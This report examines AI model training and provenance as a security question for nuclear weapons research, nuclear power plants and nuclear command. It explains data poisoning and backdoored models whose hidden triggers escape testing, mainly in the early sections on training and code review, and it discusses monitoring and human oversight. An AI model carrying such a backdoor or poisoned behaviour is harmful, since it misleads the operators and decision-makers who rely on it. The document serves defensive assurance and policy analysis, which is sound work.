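# AI model training and provenance as a security question for nuclear access

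## How AI models are made and where they meet nuclear work

Nuclear-related access is permission for an AI model to read data from, advise on or act in nuclear weapons work, nuclear command systems or nuclear plants. US weapons laboratories have given a commercial model such access since 2025, some US power plants use AI assistants for paperwork, and military planners are discussing what part AI should have in nuclear command. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text, and often images or measurements, and produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer, so whoever grants access has to ask what went into a model's training and who handled the model before it reached the customer.

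The evidence for answering those questions is the model's provenance, the documented origin and handling of its data, code and weights. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, has 405 billion of them.

### The stages of training

Developers begin by collecting text. Automatic crawlers copy public web pages, and developers add licensed books and articles, code, and material they buy or commission. Software then removes duplicates and spam and scores the rest for quality. Some developers also remove material on subjects such as weapons design.

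More people can influence this stage than any later one. The engineers who write the filters decide what to exclude, data vendors decide what to deliver, and anyone who can edit a public web page can put text where a crawler may collect it. Placing material in training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. The developer normally keeps a list of sources, the dates of the crawls and the filtering code, but seldom knows who wrote a given page. Because pages change, a list of web addresses without stored copies does not show which text the model was trained on.

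Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on very large collections of text and other data. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If w stands for all the weights together and x_t for the token at position t, training tries to make the following quantity small:

L(w) = − Σ_t log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

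The loss, L, is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. After each batch of text, the software calculates how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. Each update replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the size of the step. Meta trained Llama 3.1 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. The updates set the weights, and no person chooses any of them individually. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

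Only a few engineers can directly alter a pretraining run's code, its mix of data or its files on the computing cluster. The run leaves configuration files, a log of the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) over time, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. These records are good for detecting machine failures but are poor evidence of what the training data contained, because a small number of altered documents barely changes a loss averaged over trillions of tokens.

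Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves. The developer first adjusts the weights on worked examples of good answers, using much the same arithmetic as before. Then the model produces its own answers, people or software score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, work through a problem at length before they answer. They get much of their skill from this second step, in which they are rewarded for correct final answers.

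Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, so each item has more influence. A contractor who rates answers or an engineer who writes the scoring program can change the resulting model. Developers also train models on other models' output. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which it derives or whose output was used to train it. Developers usually keep the example sets, rater instructions and scoring code private. They publish a system card, a document on a model's tests and known faults, which tends to describe the training data in a few general sentences.

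The model is then adapted for a customer. This may involve further training on the customer's own documents (fine-tuning), which alters the weights. Adaptation may also leave the weights alone and change the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the filters on inputs and outputs, the documents the model can search, or the tools it can operate. The developer, a contractor who integrates the model into a larger product, and the customer's own staff may each do part of this work. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's warheads. He wrote in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto a secure machine. He added that the US weapons laboratories' licence covers a version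 whose guardrails (limits on what the model will do) are specially configured for national security work.

In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that classified weapons systems stay on closed networks, while supporting systems such as training pipelines, data staging areas and cloud collaboration tools often do not. He is worried about theft, but an attacker could use the same openings to change the data.

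The record of how a vendor adapted a model depends on the contract. Under a White House budget office memorandum of December 2025, M-26-04, a federal buyer may ask a vendor that did not build the language model it sells to disclose the fine-tuning, system prompts, classifiers and filters it added. The memorandum's purpose is political neutrality, but these disclosures would also be useful to a security reviewer. However, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that the requirements do not bind national security systems, where agencies are only encouraged to apply them when practicable. So for most of the uses described below, a buyer who wants this record has to negotiate for it.

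A model changes after it enters service. Developers release new versions, and between versions they or the customer may change the instructions, filters or tools. When the developer hosts the model, the model can change while its name stays the same. On an air-gapped computer, which has no connection to outside networks, someone has to carry the new weights in, which is slow but provides a chance to check them and log the change. Sometimes the customer replaces the whole model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the military had completed about 90% of the transition from Anthropic's models to other developers' on its classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that the leading developer changes every month, perhaps every week. A customer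 who switches models that often gets one with a different training history each time, and evidence about the old model does not apply to the new one.

### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule. If a controller must close a valve above a certain pressure, some line of the program compares the pressure with the limit, and a reviewer can find that line, read it and test it on both sides of the limit. Reviews of large programs often fall short of this, since nobody reads ten million lines with equal care, but each rule is still written somewhere in the code.

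The program that runs a language model is short and general. It multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer, and turns the result into probabilities. Everything specific to the model is in the weights, so the same code with different weights yields a model that behaves quite differently. A reviewer cannot look up what a single weight means, because each weight contributes to a vast range of responses and each response draws on billions of weights. Researchers can identify some internal patterns that correspond to topics or tendencies, but they cannot yet translate a whole large model into rules.

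Testers cannot try every input either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible inputs that are 20 tokens long. Because almost all inputs go untested, a model can have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass any number of tests as long as none of them contains the trigger.

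Two common software security checks work only partly for AI models. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that the weights on a laboratory's computer match the weights the developer shipped, but it gives no information about what happened before shipping. Customers can also sometimes rebuild a conventional program from its source code and compare the two copies. Rebuilding a large model would cost about as much as the original training, and the weights would usually differ anyway because of small differences in the order of arithmetic across thousands of processors. An inspector therefore has to look to a model's history for evidence that, with an ordinary program, they could hope to get from the product itself.

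### Weapons research

The best documented nuclear use is on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. On 30 January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on the machine. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Researchers from all three NNSA weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the machine. The planned applications include research on guardrails against biological threats and on the aging of plutonium, which affects how long existing warheads remain reliable. In the terms used here, the model has permission to read and to advise. Neither announcement connects it to weapons in service or to nuclear command.

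Such a model helped design Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle. The vehicle is a cone about 11 feet long that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target, but it is not itself a weapon. Engineers gave the model specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, Williams wrote, and it generated thousands of initial designs. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer, reduced the number of candidates. Engineers and the model then refined the design in repeated rounds, and people made the final selection. In May 2026 scientists twice dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and both tests succeeded, according to NNSA (2026).

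The agency called the product 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but gave no baseline for the comparison. Williams put the saving at perhaps tenfold per flight test. The flights are good evidence that a commercial model can contribute to working hardware, but not that its training was clean, since a model with a backdoor could still produce a sound airframe. Outsiders also can't easily tell which model was used. Williams calls it a frontier commercial model that an industry team loaded onto Venado. An OpenAI model is the obvious candidate, given the laboratory's earlier announcements, but the description would also fit a later version than o3 or another developer's product.

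NNSA also uses narrower kinds of AI. Surrogate models, which learn to approximate a slow physics simulation, speed up stockpile analysis, and digital twins, computer replicas of existing weapons, help predict how those weapons will age. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, NNSA is still only exploring the use of AI across a warhead's whole life, from new materials through design and manufacture to surveillance. A laboratory can train a surrogate on its own simulations, so the surrogate's provenance is much less of a concern than that of a model first trained on data crawled from the web.

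Larger plans are coming. On 1 December, NNSA (2025) issued a request for information titled "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". An agency uses such a request to learn what industry could supply, without promising to buy. NNSA asked about classified development and deployment, curating training data, building and improving models, and forms of partnership, with replies due by 23 January 2026. Its aims included faster weapons development and "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". If contracts for this work follow, government data would be used to train models as well as in the questions researchers put to finished ones. NNSA would then hold part of the training record and share responsibility for it.

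NNSA is adding computing capacity for such work. On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, that is the first authorised enterprise-wide to process Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. The cloud will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the national programme of AI for science that President Trump launched in November 2025. On 16 July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. Their processors will handle both physics simulation and agentic AI, meaning models that carry out chains of actions with software tools. NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. These investments are confirmed, but they do not establish which models will run on the machines or what those models will be allowed to do.

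### Military networks and power plants

The Pentagon's 2026 agreements are broader than the Los Alamos arrangement and less specific about uses. On 1 May the department announced that eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) would deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic is not among them, and in September a US appeals court upheld its designation as a supply-chain risk, as BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reported. The classified networks are at Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for top secret and other highly sensitive information. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight were already authorised to operate there. By September some were: Michael told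 reporters that military users of Maven, an intelligence and targeting system from the contractor Palantir, were working with OpenAI's and xAI's models, as Vincent reported.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover Pentagon contracts signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes that became the basis of the AI tools on classified networks. One contract concerns OpenAI's classified deployment, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

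None of this establishes a nuclear use. The stated purposes are to synthesize data, improve understanding of the situation and support decisions, and DefenseScoop's report on the announcement does not mention nuclear command. A classified network may carry intelligence that eventually reaches people with nuclear duties, so the agreements are relevant background, but it would be a mistake to count them as AI in nuclear command.

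The confirmed uses of language models at nuclear power plants in the United States concern documents. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that it was installing Atomic Canyon's assistant, Neutron Enterprise, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. Staff use it to search and summarise the plant's very large store of technical and regulatory records. It is not connected to the plant's controls, so it cannot move a valve or a control rod. An error could still affect the equipment through a person, for instance if the assistant retrieved a superseded procedure and a technician followed it. For licensing, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a toolkit in 2026 in which generative AI drafts permit documents and looks for gaps in them, according to Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*.

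China's ADANES proposal would take AI much closer to the reactor. ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is a concept in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a reactor core that could not sustain a chain reaction by itself. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI architecture for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Zaremba, who treats ADANES as the name of the AI system, cites the newspaper China Daily's description of five layers: a common data infrastructure, physics-based world models, control of physical systems, coordination of software agents, and "continuous evolution".

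The control layer would give AI permission to act, which the US document assistants lack. The evolution layer is an equal problem for provenance, because it suggests a system that would keep changing after approval. China is developing a platform to verify the engineering, but the published description doesn't specify how much of the control would be done by trained models and how much by conventional automation. ADANES is still a plan, unlike the assistant at Diablo Canyon.

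### What is known about nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions about nuclear forces and direct them. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces automation in NC3 from the SAGE air defence network of the 1950s, whose computers processed radar data, to the satellites that by the 1970s distinguished missile plumes from the background by their infrared signature. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), early warning is still semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the information and assessing the threat.

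Several projects would bring newer AI into the warning stage. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that judges from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile, to reduce false tracks. Agahi also reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that analysts miss. Researchers at Sandia are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command settings, according to CSIS. All of this is research or development, and none of these accounts shows a large language model in operational use in NC3.

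US policy has stayed general. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires positive human action. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use. In January 2026, Hays found no explicit US decision to integrate AI into NC3's critical decision points. Agahi still treated how to integrate AI as an open question in mid-November.

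OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That phrase would surely cover a launch order, but it might not cover a summary of sensor data for a warning officer, who would still make the decision.

In that middle ground, the open record does not show whether any language model already sorts, translates or summarises material that reaches warning officers or nuclear planners. For the warning projects, it does not identify the training data or the people who could alter it. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told the New York Times that no state has handed the launch button to AI, but that AI systems now shape all the information and analysis behind a launch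 decision. His remarks appear in Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic account of the newspaper's investigation. He agrees with Hays about the launch button, but his claim about information and analysis goes further than the published US evidence, which mostly shows exploration and prototypes.

The same investigation, which drew on more than a hundred recent Chinese studies, found fears in China's military that American AI could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A study from two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms might amplify false data in a crisis and lead China's own commanders into a catastrophic decision. These writings are evidence of what Chinese analysts fear, but they don't establish what either country has installed.

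## Deciding how much assurance a nuclear use needs

The document assistant at Diablo Canyon and the missile-tracking software under development for the US Space Force are both nuclear uses of AI, but demanding the same evidence about the training of each would be wasteful. Gathering that evidence takes time and money, and for a commercial model some of it may no longer exist. An organisation therefore has to decide how much evidence it needs before it asks a supplier for records or starts testing. The amount depends mostly on what a wrong output could lead to and whether anybody would notice in time.

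### Grading a proposed use

How much assurance a nuclear use needs depends mostly on what the model can read, whom it advises, what it can change, how fast people act on its output, and whether they can undo an error.

A model can leak only the information it can read. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, gives the modelling of warhead ageing as an example of lower operational risk, since that work stays largely inside the Department of Energy, but adds that a poorly secured model could still leak technical data about weapons. So a use can need strict secrecy even when nobody acts on the output for months. An outsider who gets text into the documents a model reads may also be able to steer its answers.

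The audience matters because not every reader can check what they receive. A technician who gets a wrong procedure number from a search assistant usually has the procedure at hand to check against. A head of state who gets a two-line summary has neither the raw data nor the time to go through it. Extra people between the model and the decision improve the odds of catching an error, but only if they look at something besides the model's output.

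Models differ in how much they can change. A search tool that only displays pages changes nothing, while other models write drafts or computer code, and some can change equipment settings, as the control layer in China's ADANES plan would. Permission lists can understate a model's influence. For example, if a physicist runs analysis code that a model wrote without reading it closely, the model has influenced the result.

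A check helps only if it can be finished before people act on the output. If a competent person needs an hour to compare an output with the original data, colleagues who act on it after a week can have it checked first, but those who have to act within five minutes cannot.

The remaining feature is whether people can undo the error. A laboratory can withdraw a mistaken report, and an operator can usually reopen a valve, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A false warning is harder to classify, because officers can correct it after it reaches a leader, but by then the other side may have seen forces go on alert.

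Averaging the five answers would be a mistake. A model that only writes summaries can't change anything directly, which would lower its average even if its readers had only three minutes to act. Speed and irreversibility should count for more than the other factors because they remove the chance to correct mistakes.

Three levels of assurance are enough for most purposes. At the low level, people will notice an error and correct it before it does harm, so the developer's published documents and ordinary software security will usually be enough. At the intermediate level, an error could affect a decision about weapons or a plant, but qualified people have the time and independent data to catch it. The organisation should then know the model's lineage and who adapted it, and should fund the independent checking rather than assume it will happen. At the high level, people may act before anyone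 can check the output, or may be unable to reverse what they have done. Later checks won't make up for a bad model, so the evidence for trusting it has to come from its history and from tests of it. If that evidence is not available, the organisation should refuse access or redesign the use so that it falls to a lower level. Secrecy needs a separate grade because a model whose advice is harmless can still contain warhead data.

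### No agreed method for nuclear command

Attendees at a 2025 workshop on AI in NC3 knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to extend its use there, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists held the unclassified workshop on 27 February for 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. A classified procedure may exist, since the finding covers only what attendees could say in an open meeting. It still carries some weight because they included officials from the executive and legislative branches.

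The attendees did agree on rough rankings of risk. They put maintenance, logistics and force management at the low end, and war planning, targeting and decision support higher. One reason was that a planning model would need a great deal of information about adversaries' capabilities and intentions, and much of what planners have is theory or estimate. The attendees also worried more about outputs that nobody could validate and that were meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people can validate and use without time pressure.

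How much assurance an early-warning use needs depends partly on the kind of software. The workshop's report lists early warning among the low-stakes areas, while the Federation of American Scientists memo treats AI in early warning as a much more serious matter than warhead ageing. This difference comes largely from the software being considered. Workshop attendees had in mind older programs that merge data streams by fixed rules, and they saw more risk once they considered generative AI, which includes language models. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that militaries have used rule-based automation in nuclear operations for decades. An engineer can read such rules, but a language model that summarises reports has no written rule for what to leave out.

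The workshop's report also recommends comparing each AI proposal with other ways of getting the same benefit. Supporters of AI in NC3 often say it will give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a change of doctrine or organisation might provide that time with less risk, and that AI could even leave them less time, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions. This comparison belongs at the start of any grading, because an agency that can get the same extra time by changing a procedure has little reason to take on a model whose training it can't inspect.

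The memo proposes a common risk framework. US Strategic Command, NNSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with Strategic Command. That office and DARPA would also gain seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, or at least on one of its subcommittees. The council is the joint body of the Defense and Energy departments that oversees the arsenal.

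Under the framework, evaluators would measure how often a model confidently produces false statements, using data like what it would handle in service, some of it highly sensitive. They would observe whether operators rely on the system too much when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the system and its operators together. Observing operators under strain is especially useful because tests on rested volunteers in an office are poor predictors of how a watch officer will act at four in the morning. However, the memo sets no thresholds, such as how many false statements are too many. It names poisoned training data and tampered code as threats, but the remedy it offers is to attack the finished system with known methods. An agency using the framework could therefore approve a model without asking where it came from.

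### Limits on accidental detonation

Weapon designers, by contrast, work to explicit numbers. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, gives three limits:

- In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
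- In abnormal conditions such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, before the weapon receives its enabling signals, the probability must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Specialists call the limits on premature detonation the Walske criteria. Carl Walske set them out in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission when he chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the forerunner of the Nuclear Weapons Council.

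Engineers meet these limits with hardware that fails in predictable ways. A barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from stray electrical energy. Switches called stronglinks open a path through the barrier only when they receive a particular pattern of pulses. The weapon must not store the pattern that signifies human intent, so a person has to enter it. Weaklinks are parts that a detonation requires but that fail under less stress than the stronglinks, so a fierce fire disables the weapon before breaching the barrier. The Department of Defense treats this kind of safety, which concerns how things fail, separately from reliability, which concerns what must work. Language models have no equivalent of a weaklink. A faulty model may keep producing fluent text, and its readers may see no sign of the fault.

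Numerical limits don't guarantee that every weapon meets them. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an account of an earlier review panel's recommendations, reports that most of the weapons then in the stockpile would need to be modified to meet modern criteria unless the government retired them. For some weapons, the data for a credible safety analysis did not exist.

Anyone who wants a similar limit for AI has to count how often the system will face the chance of an error. Suppose that warning software screens 1,000 events a day and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. The expected number of false alarms is

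1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 per day,

or one every 100 days. An accuracy of 99.999% sounds excellent, but it would produce about 15 false alarms in a four-year presidential term. Since real attacks are so rare, nearly every alarm would be false.

US practice reduces this problem by requiring agreement between sensors. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems detect a possible threat. For example, a satellite might detect the heat of a launch, and a radar might then confirm the track. If each sensor system wrongly flags one event in 100,000, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same event once in 10 billion. At 1,000 events a day, that is about once in 27,000 years.

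If one model processes the reports from both sensors, a fault in it could produce both errors at once, and false alarms could return to one every 100 days. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards thought to be independent. So a model's position in a system can matter more than its accuracy. Testing also couldn't confirm a rate of one in 10 billion, because nobody could run enough trials.

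### Standards against sabotage

The Walske criteria deal with accidents. A probability calculated for random events, such as lightning strikes, does not predict what a saboteur will achieve, because a saboteur might search for the pattern of pulses that opens a stronglink. Likewise, the trigger for a backdoor in a model may almost never occur by chance, but the attacker who planted it can choose when to use it.

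Nuclear Enterprise Assurance is NNSA's programme to prevent, detect or mitigate that kind of threat to US nuclear weapons and the capabilities that support them. In a primer on its cyber strategy, NNSA defines subversion and sabotage as malicious activities intended to degrade or disrupt a weapon's reliability and performance. Staff have to verify the integrity of weapons and processes from design to decommissioning. Many US weapons date from the 1970s and 1980s and contain little digital technology, so each modern replacement part could introduce a vulnerability that the original design did not have.

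The accompanying ten-year strategy covers the physical equipment used to design, build and test weapon components, and the information technology that a weapon needs for its core functions. A language model that helps engineers design a part would seem to belong among the supporting capabilities, and a hidden bias in its suggestions would fit the definition of subversion. The primer sets no test for a trained model, but it shows that NNSA already accepts the principle behind provenance, which is that people must protect integrity from the first design because inspecting the finished product is not enough.

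The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards for nuclear weapons in the department's custody. Staff must prevent a nuclear yield in accidents; deliberate arming or launch without proper orders; inadvertent arming or launch; and unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to loss of a weapon or its unauthorised use. Officials must formally certify software before it is used in nuclear operations and re-evaluate it throughout a weapon system's life. The instruction also covers supply chains and emerging technologies. But it refers to a separate directive for the safety and security of nuclear command and control, so it does not show how officials would certify a model at a warning centre.

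Both departments also vet people before they take up nuclear weapons duties. Officials investigate their background, assess their medical fitness, read their personnel file, verify their qualifications and interview them, then keep evaluating them for as long as they hold the job. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, at least two certified people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect act by the other. A record of a model's data and lineage is the nearest equivalent to a background investigation. The two-person rule also suggests caution about using a second model to check the first, because if both derive from the same earlier model, they may share the fault that the check is meant to find.

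### Requirements at nuclear plants

Plant regulators grade equipment by its function. Under the long-standing US definition, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after the accidents its designers had to plan for, to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to limit the release of radiation. Such equipment must meet strict quality-assurance rules, which also apply to suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements classify equipment by similar criteria: its safety function, the consequences of its failure, how often it will be needed, and how soon after an accident begins it will be needed. The five-part grading above considers failure and timing for much the same reasons.

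The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a strategic plan for AI in 2023 that describes rising levels of autonomy. The lowest level is software that offers insights to people who make the decisions, and the highest is software that operates without human intervention. The commission expects to apply more scrutiny as autonomy rises, but it presented the levels as a planning aid, not as licensing criteria. In *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks*, Spirito, Kerby and colleagues (2023), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University, advise regulators to go further and require a risk assessment and a human-factors study before a plant introduces AI. They also recommend extending cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI, though none of their advice is binding.

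Under the US definition, software that controlled a reactor's shutdown would be safety-related, but a document assistant like the one at Diablo Canyon normally would not. That seems right in most cases. But a classification built around equipment can underrate a document assistant, because it leaves out the assistant's indirect effect on safety through a technician who relies on it.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

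A common response to worries about AI in nuclear command is that a person will always make the final decision, and this argument has strengths. If a model's output cannot trigger a weapon, a faulty model can at worst give bad advice, which people can reject. Only the President can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons, and the intent signal for a weapon has to come from a person. A rule reserving the decision for humans is also short enough to put in a statute or an agreement between rivals.

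A false alarm in November 1979 gives the argument some support. A training scenario ran by mistake on the live computers of the North American air defence command and displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and ended the alarm. They could overrule the computer because they had another source of information and enough time to check it.

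The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, has published the best-known reply. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a concern among the organisation's advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Several of the 32 specialists interviewed for the paper feared that leaders could make "good decisions based on bad information".

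The interviewees said an adversary might poison data, blind sensors or send a leader a convincing fake recording of a trusted adviser. They said a system that no one has tampered with could mislead too. A language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing in seconds, and a president might take the polish as a sign that staff had already weighed the contents. After a warning of attack, leaders also choose under extreme time pressure from options that others prepared, and they may never have rehearsed the decision. A faulty summary could unintentionally narrow the choice further.

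These judgements come from interviews, and Shaw and colleagues do not present them as a consensus. Other work supports the judgements about human behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists workshop discussed considerable research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In some studies, people followed a machine's instructions even when they could see good reasons not to. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues gave the same warning about early-warning systems, although they also expected well-designed automation to reduce accidents and give leaders more time.

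In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, thinks that AI outside the nuclear command system, in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems, will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and that the decision-makers may not know it. For example, an analyst might use a language model for a routine report, a second analyst might cite the report, and the model's error would then reach a nuclear briefing with nothing to show that it came from AI. He wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. This would take little effort to introduce and would at least show officers which statements to check first.

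Leaders have always depended on information that other people filtered. Sensors failed and staff made mistakes long before language models, and Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI might not differ much from earlier ones. But analysts in different offices tend to make different mistakes, so they can sometimes correct each other. If they all use the same model, one flaw in its training can produce the same mistake in every office, and the agreement between their reports will look like confirmation.

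The reply is therefore right about sufficiency, though the interviews alone don't prove it. A human decision-maker is a strong safeguard against a model that acts on its own, but guards against a model that gives false information only if the person has time to check it and a source that did not pass through the model. A grading should give credit for human control when both conditions hold, and very little when either is missing. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, General Cotton of Strategic Command, who promised Congress that humans would stay in the loop, also told a 2024 conference that research must map the cascading risks and unintended pathways AI could bring into nuclear decisions.

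### What the law says about launch decisions

US law barely addresses advice from AI. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, or the requirement for human action in carrying out a presidential order. The section does not define "compromise" or prohibit any particular use. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase has lacked a clear definition.

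The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill is firmer. The text, which the committee finished on 10 June, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. For autonomous weapons and military AI more broadly, the draft would require human supervision, a way to stop the system and a record of how it selects targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could provide useful evidence of how models behave in service. The draft has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the President signs it.

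The draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed doing so in a separate bill on 2 June, according to the Arms Control Association. It is less clear whether the draft bans AI from nuclear warning. A lawyer could argue that a model which summarises sensor reports contributes to a launch decision, but the more natural reading is that the draft's ban covers only the decision, not the information used to make it.

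International statements have a similar gap. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The one partial exception is a 2022 promise, noted by Shanahan, in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could well include a summary for a warning officer. The State Department put similar words into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version omits them. None of these commitments is binding, and the workshop attendees found no agreed account of what human control means in practice.

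### Two cases

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the grading. Both use the same commercial language model, so any difference in the evidence required comes from the use. The developer trained the model on web text and other data, and a contractor then fine-tuned it for government work. It runs on an air-gapped classified computer, and the supplier delivers a new version twice a year.

In one case, the model helps a weapons laboratory study how plutonium ages. It reads classified measurements, simulation results and published papers. It suggests experiments, writes analysis code and drafts summaries for physicists, who may take weeks or months to act on them. It cannot alter the laboratory's official data or stockpile assessment. Before a conclusion enters that assessment, a separate group repeats the analysis from the raw measurements with code the model did not write.

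In the other case, the model works at a warning centre, where it reads processed satellite and radar reports, together with intelligence messages, and summarises them in a short paragraph for the duty officers. It cannot send an alert or change the sensor data. The centre handles 1,000 events a day, and the officers have a few minutes to assess each possible threat and report to their commanders. They can open the original reports on another screen, but may not have time when the centre is busy.

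| | Plutonium-ageing research | Warning-centre summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Classified measurements, simulations, published papers | Satellite and radar reports, intelligence messages |
| Advises | Laboratory physicists | Duty officers assessing possible attacks |
| Can change | Drafts and analysis code | The wording of summaries |
| Time before people act | Weeks or months | Minutes |
| Undoing an error | Possible until the stockpile assessment, costly afterwards | Possible until officers report upwards, perhaps not afterwards |
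| Independent check | A separate group repeats the analysis | Officers open the original reports if they have time |
| Assurance needed | Intermediate | High |
| Secrecy needed | High | High |

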